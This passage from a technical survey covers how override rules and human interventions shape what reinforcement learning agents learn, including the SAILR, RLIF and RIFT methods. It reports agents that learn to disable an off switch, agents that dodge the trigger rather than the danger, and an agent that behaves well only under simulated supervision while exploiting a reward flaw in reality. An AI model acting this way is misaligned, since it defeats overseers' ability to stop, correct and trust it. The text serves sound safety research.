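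A designer who relies on human approval can also plant harmless test prompts, as Anthropic did, and vary how many requests come before them. Assigning that number at random would separate the effect of the earlier requests from differences between people. The tests should use the actual supervisors, doing their own work, since nobody yet knows how closely their accuracy matches that of paid testers.

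## How overrides change what the agent learns

If the agent is still learning while the override rule is on, some of its training data come from steps on which the fallback acted instead. The agent may therefore learn to do well only with the rule on, and removing the rule would then expose mistakes that nobody saw during training.

### Training on a mixture of two policies

Suppose an expert always slows the car before a sharp bend. The agent's data then contain many bends taken at a safe speed and none approached too fast, so the agent gets no practice in a situation that it would create by itself. Xue and colleagues prove a limit on this mismatch:

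$$\lVert d_{\text{mix}} - d_{\pi} \rVert_1 \le \frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \pi_E(\cdot\mid s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s)\rVert_1$$

Here $d_{\text{mix}}$ is the share of time the agent and expert together spend in each state, and $d_{\pi}$ is the share the agent would spend there alone. Both give later steps less weight. The override rate $\beta$ gives more weight to steps where the two policies differ. Each distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no overlap.

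With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and an average difference of 0.2 between the policies, an override rate of 5% gives a limit of 0.99, about half the maximum. At 20% the limit is 3.96, which is above the maximum and so guarantees nothing. The corresponding limit on lost return is even looser. With rewards between 0 and 1, it reaches 100, the largest possible loss, at the 5% rate. Real agents can do much better than these worst cases, as Xue and colleagues' agents did when they drove without the expert. But a designer who plans to remove the rule should want overrides to become rare during training, because both limits tighten as the override rate falls.

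### Which algorithms ignore overrides

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse what an agent learns when something else can change its actions. Their model, the Modified-Action Markov Decision Process, adds one element to the usual description of a reinforcement learning task, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. The new element is

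$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

the probability that action $a$ takes effect in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Without overrides, this is simply $\pi(a\mid s)$.

Learning algorithms respond differently to $P_A$ because they estimate the value of the next step differently. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the supervisor would allow it. Another algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of either the next action that took effect (the "empirical" version) or an action drawn from the agent's own policy (the "virtual" version).

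In the warehouse example, suppose the short aisle is now always clear and is worth 8.1, compared with 6.56 for the long aisle. A cautious supervisor overrides the choice of the short aisle nine times in ten and sends the cart down the long one. One step before the junction, Q-learning values moving to the junction at $0.9 \times 8.1$, or 7.29. Empirical Sarsa averages over the aisles the cart actually takes and gets $0.9 \times (0.9 \times 6.56 + 0.1 \times 8.1)$, or 6.04. If a back route that avoids the junction is worth 6.5, the Q-learning cart still goes to the junction, where the supervisor keeps overriding it, while the empirical Sarsa cart takes the back route. Virtual Sarsa learns the same values as Q-learning.

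Empirical Sarsa avoids states where overrides will reduce its reward, but on the current step it still proposes whatever action would be best without an override. Evolution strategies, a family of algorithms that try variations of a whole policy and keep those that get the most reward, can change both which states the agent avoids and which action it proposes on the current step.

Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms on two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent passes a bottle of whisky that gives a small reward but makes many of its later actions random.

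| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

None of the algorithms handles both the off switch and the whisky correctly. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions leaves the off switch alone but also ignores the whisky's effects. An algorithm that takes such changes into account responds to the whisky's effects but also interferes with the off switch.

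The designer can handle both cases correctly by choosing which action to record in the training data. Q-learning ignores a change to the agent's action if the data contain the action that was executed. If they contain the action the agent proposed, Q-learning treats the change as part of how the world works. So a designer could record the executed action when a supervisor overrides the agent, and the proposed action when the whisky changes what the agent does.

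The proof that Q-learning ignores overrides assumes that every action takes effect repeatedly in every state. A rule that always blocks a dangerous action violates this assumption, because the agent never finds out what the action would have done. The proof also covers only agents that store a separate value for each state and action, not the neural networks used in most of the systems described so far.

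### Imitating the correction or penalising the mistake

If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, an agent that imitates the correction learns to brake hard at the last moment. Learning not to get so close would be better, but that requires treating the override as evidence against the agent's earlier action. The designer can add a penalty for being overridden to the task's ordinary reward, or use overrides as the only reward signal.

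SAILR, the method that compares an action's danger with the fallback's, records each override in the agent's training data as the end of the attempt, with a reward of −1. The agent also loses everything it could have earned afterwards. Wagener and colleagues prove that the best policy under this scheme never triggers an override if every blocked action has an allowed alternative in the same state. Rewards are otherwise never negative, so replacing a blocked action with an allowed one removes the penalty without reducing any other reward.

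If a state has no allowed action, the agent may still learn to enter it and accept the penalty. Suppose one corridor earns 5 points but ends in a state where the rule blocks every action, while another route earns 3 points and is safe throughout. Ignoring discounting, the corridor is worth 4 points after a 1-point penalty, so the agent learns to take it. It will keep taking the corridor after training, when there is no fallback to rescue it at the end.

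Something like this may have happened with the half-cheetah, the simulated runner with a permitted height range. One version of the rule predicted the height only one step ahead, after the proposed action. It prevented every violation during training, but the trained agent was consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think the likely reason is that some states had no allowed action. A rule that looks one step ahead may detect a problem too late for any of the agent's actions to avoid an override. Agents trained with a rule that looked several steps ahead were consistently safe without it.

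The condition is also easy to break when the fallback can do things the agent can't, such as cutting the power. The agent still needs an acceptable action of its own. In case E, a coding agent has one if it can ask the user which branches to delete.

TS2C, the value-gap method from Xue and colleagues, doesn't end the attempt when the expert takes over. It subtracts 1 from the reward on the step before each overridden step, and its performance depended strongly on this penalty. Like empirical Sarsa, it estimates the value of the next step using the mixture of agent and expert, so its estimates include the expert's future help. An agent could learn to rely on that help if a short rescue earns it the 20 points for arriving and loses it only a few in penalties. That doesn't seem to have happened in the driving tests, where the override rate fell quickly once the agent began to drive.

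### Using the override as the only reward

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) drops the task reward. The agent gets −1 for the step before an override and 0 for every other step. The supervisor has to override at informative moments but doesn't have to be good at the task. For example, a person can often see that a robot is about to drop something without being able to steer it well.

Luo and colleagues tested how much the timing matters by simulating two kinds of supervisor. One stepped in at random. The other had a value function for the task, separate from its own skill at the task. It stepped in 95% of the time when its own action was better than the agent's by a set margin, and 5% of the time otherwise. The tasks were turning a pen with a robotic hand and moving two simulated legged robots. The table averages the results over three experts of different skill. The pen score is the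 success rate in percent. For the other two tasks, 100 is the level of a reference expert.

| Task | RLIF, value-based timing | RLIF, random timing | Best method that imitates corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 |
| Walker | 103.8 | 67.1 | 67.4 |
| Hopper | 108.5 | 90.9 | 51.3 |

The timing mattered most when the expert was poor. On Walker, with an expert that scored only about 20, the agent scored 102.9 with value-based timing and 19.1 with random timing. With the best expert, it scored 109.0 with value-based timing and 106.5 with random timing. An agent that imitated the best expert's corrections, given at random, scored slightly higher, at 112.7, so imitation is a reasonable choice if the corrections are good.

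The two supervisors differed in how much they intervened, as well as when. The random schedules put the expert in control for 30% to 85% of steps, while value-based overrides became rarer as the agent improved. Random overrides contain no information about the task, so the agents' fairly high scores under them were probably due in large part to the expert demonstrations that every agent started with.

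The value-based supervisor's value function also came from a much better policy than the poor experts it was paired with. When Luo and colleagues replaced it with one based on a policy that scored about 10, the score of the Walker agent with the weakest expert fell from 102.9 to 33.6. RLIF can therefore make up for a supervisor's poor actions only if the supervisor judges well when to override.

A human operator also trained a real robot arm this way. After about 20 minutes, the arm inserted a peg into a tight hole in all 20 test attempts. In a separate task, it learned to unfold a cloth and succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts.

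### Avoiding overrides without doing the task

If avoiding overrides is an agent's only reward, the agent can do well by not attempting its task. For example, a car that never leaves its parking space never triggers an override. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) show in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that this is a general problem. In the simulated game Lunar Lander, they applied a rule that stopped the spacecraft if it descended too fast near the ground, and the RLIF agent learned to stay away from the ground.

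The geometry in the title comes from describing each policy by the share of time, $d(s,a)$, that it spends on each combination of state and action. The descriptions of all possible policies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and usually a great many dimensions. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability of an override, a policy's override rate is

$$\mathcal{I}(d)=\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

The override rate is a linear function, so the policies with the lowest rate form one face of the shape. If the rule overrides every departure from a single expert's behaviour, that face is a single point, and the agent can avoid overrides only by copying the expert. A rule that blocks only one action in one state produces a large face, which includes many policies that accomplish nothing.

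Pronovost and colleagues' method, RIFT, chooses among these policies by staying close to a prior policy $\pi_0$, which the agent has usually learned from demonstrations. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the agent's policy has moved from the prior one and $\omega$ is a small weight. When $\omega$ is close to zero, avoiding overrides comes first, and the prior policy decides everything the rule leaves open. With the rule against fast descents, the RIFT agent landed.

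RIFT needs a prior policy that contains information about the task. Pronovost and colleagues tested this with a prior policy that had learned only from overrides. It succeeded almost half the time, and RIFT barely improved it.

They also tested both methods with unreliable overrides. The table shows how often the trained agents landed successfully in Lunar Lander with the rule switched off.

| Overrides during training | RLIF | RIFT |
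|---|---|---|
| Immediate and accurate | 62% | 99% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Rule misses 90% of the steps it should override | 45% | 99% |
| False alarm in 80% of attempts | 47% | 92% |
| False alarm in 99% of attempts | 59% | 61% |

People tend to step in only after progress has stalled, so penalizing the step just before the override may punish the wrong action. Missed overrides did RIFT little harm because they only reduce the average penalty. False alarms did more harm because each override ended the attempt, so the agent saw less of what came later.

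Pronovost and colleagues tested RLIF under harder conditions than the original experiments did. They used their own method with the prior term removed to represent RLIF, and the supervisor only stopped the agent, so the agent had no corrections to learn from. All their supervisors were simulated.

Ending the attempt at an override can itself distort what the agent learns. In RIFT's experiments, when each override ended the task but carried no penalty, the agent still learned to avoid overrides, and its success rate collapsed. This happened because an overridden agent lost all the reward it could have earned later, and that loss outweighed the pull of the prior policy. RIFT therefore estimates the value of the next state as though the attempt had continued. SAILR uses the same loss deliberately, but it also has a task reward, which an agent gives up if it avoids overrides by doing nothing.

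### When the rule overrides good behaviour

Overriding a sound action teaches the agent that the action was bad. In case A, a rule that blocks every overtake, combined with a penalty, trains the agent never to overtake, and the agent keeps avoiding overtakes after the rule is removed. The false alarm then makes every later journey somewhat worse.

Pronovost and colleagues tested this by setting the Lunar Lander rule to cover descent speeds the expert used. They compared versions with no overlap, partial overlap and full overlap. The RLIF agents again avoided the ground. The RIFT agents landed, but approached more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy had. Some also circled back to try again after a failed first attempt, which neither of the other two had done.

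An agent can sometimes find an acceptable way around a false alarm. In the landing example, it could do so because a slower landing was possible and the rule allowed it. If a rule overrides every way of doing a task, the agent can avoid overrides only by not doing the task. Even where another way exists, it may be slower, and the low override rate won't show the designer the delay.

### Avoiding the trigger instead of the danger

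In the opposite failure, an agent avoids overrides but is still dangerous. Some of the Lunar Lander rules covered only the spacecraft's horizontal movement. RIFT agents trained under these rules learned to satisfy them, and when the agents failed, they crashed into the ground, which the rules did not cover. The Road Runner agent also found states where its classifier failed, but in that case the game rewarded it for finding them.

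Langlois and Everitt's third small task gives a more worrying example. A supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting it act for real, and stopped it if it exploited a flaw in the reward during the simulation. Evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved well in the simulation but exploited the flaw in reality. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa produced agents that exploited the flaw in both, so the supervisor kept stopping them. Langlois and Everitt consider these agents arguably preferable, despite getting less reward, because they make the flaw obvious.

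A rule can also get worse without any such adaptation, because training removes the dangers the rule detects best. Suppose an early agent proposes 100 dangerous actions in every 10,000, of which ninety are of a familiar kind and ten are of an unfamiliar kind. The rule catches 90% of the familiar kind and 20% of the unfamiliar kind. Penalties then reduce the familiar kind to ten but leave the unfamiliar kind at ten, because the agent seldom receives a penalty for it.

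| Per 10,000 actions | Early agent | Later agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions proposed | 100 | 20 |
| Correct overrides | 83 | 11 |
| Missed dangers | 17 | 9 |
| Miss rate | 17% | 45% |

The miss rate has more than doubled, even though the agent is safer and the rule is the same. Correct overrides have fallen by 87% but missed dangers by only 47%, so someone who watches only the override count will overestimate how much the agent has improved.

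### Keeping the rule useful as the agent changes

One remedy is to retrain the rule on fresh labels from the current agent. SAILR includes an optional step that updates the rule with new data during training. The new labels must include a random sample of the actions that the rule let through, because labelling only the overridden ones will never reveal a danger that the rule misses. As in Pong, this requires more labelling as the agent improves. With the later agent in the table, about one in 1,100 of the actions that the rule lets through is a missed danger, so finding 50 of them would take about 55,000 labels.

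The designer can also let the threshold or the signal adjust to new data, as AIM and ConformalDAgger do. Xue and colleagues instead fixed their thresholds in advance, at levels that kept the average override rate below 5%. An adaptive threshold can keep the number of requests or the measured error rate near a target as the agent changes. But no threshold can separate a new danger from safe behaviour if both produce the same signal.

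The simplest remedy is to keep the rule on after training. The agent then works under the same conditions it learned in, so it matters less whether it could act safely without the rule. This isn't always possible, since some rules depend on planning that is too slow for normal use, or on a person who won't be there. Keeping the rule on also leaves only one layer of protection. If the agent has learned to rely on the rule, it will keep proposing dangerous actions, and any that the rule misses will be carried out.

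A designer can measure this dependence by running the trained agent in a simulator without the rule, even if they intend to keep the rule on. Wagener and colleagues' half-cheetah committed no safety violations with the rule on, but it did commit them when they ran it without the rule.
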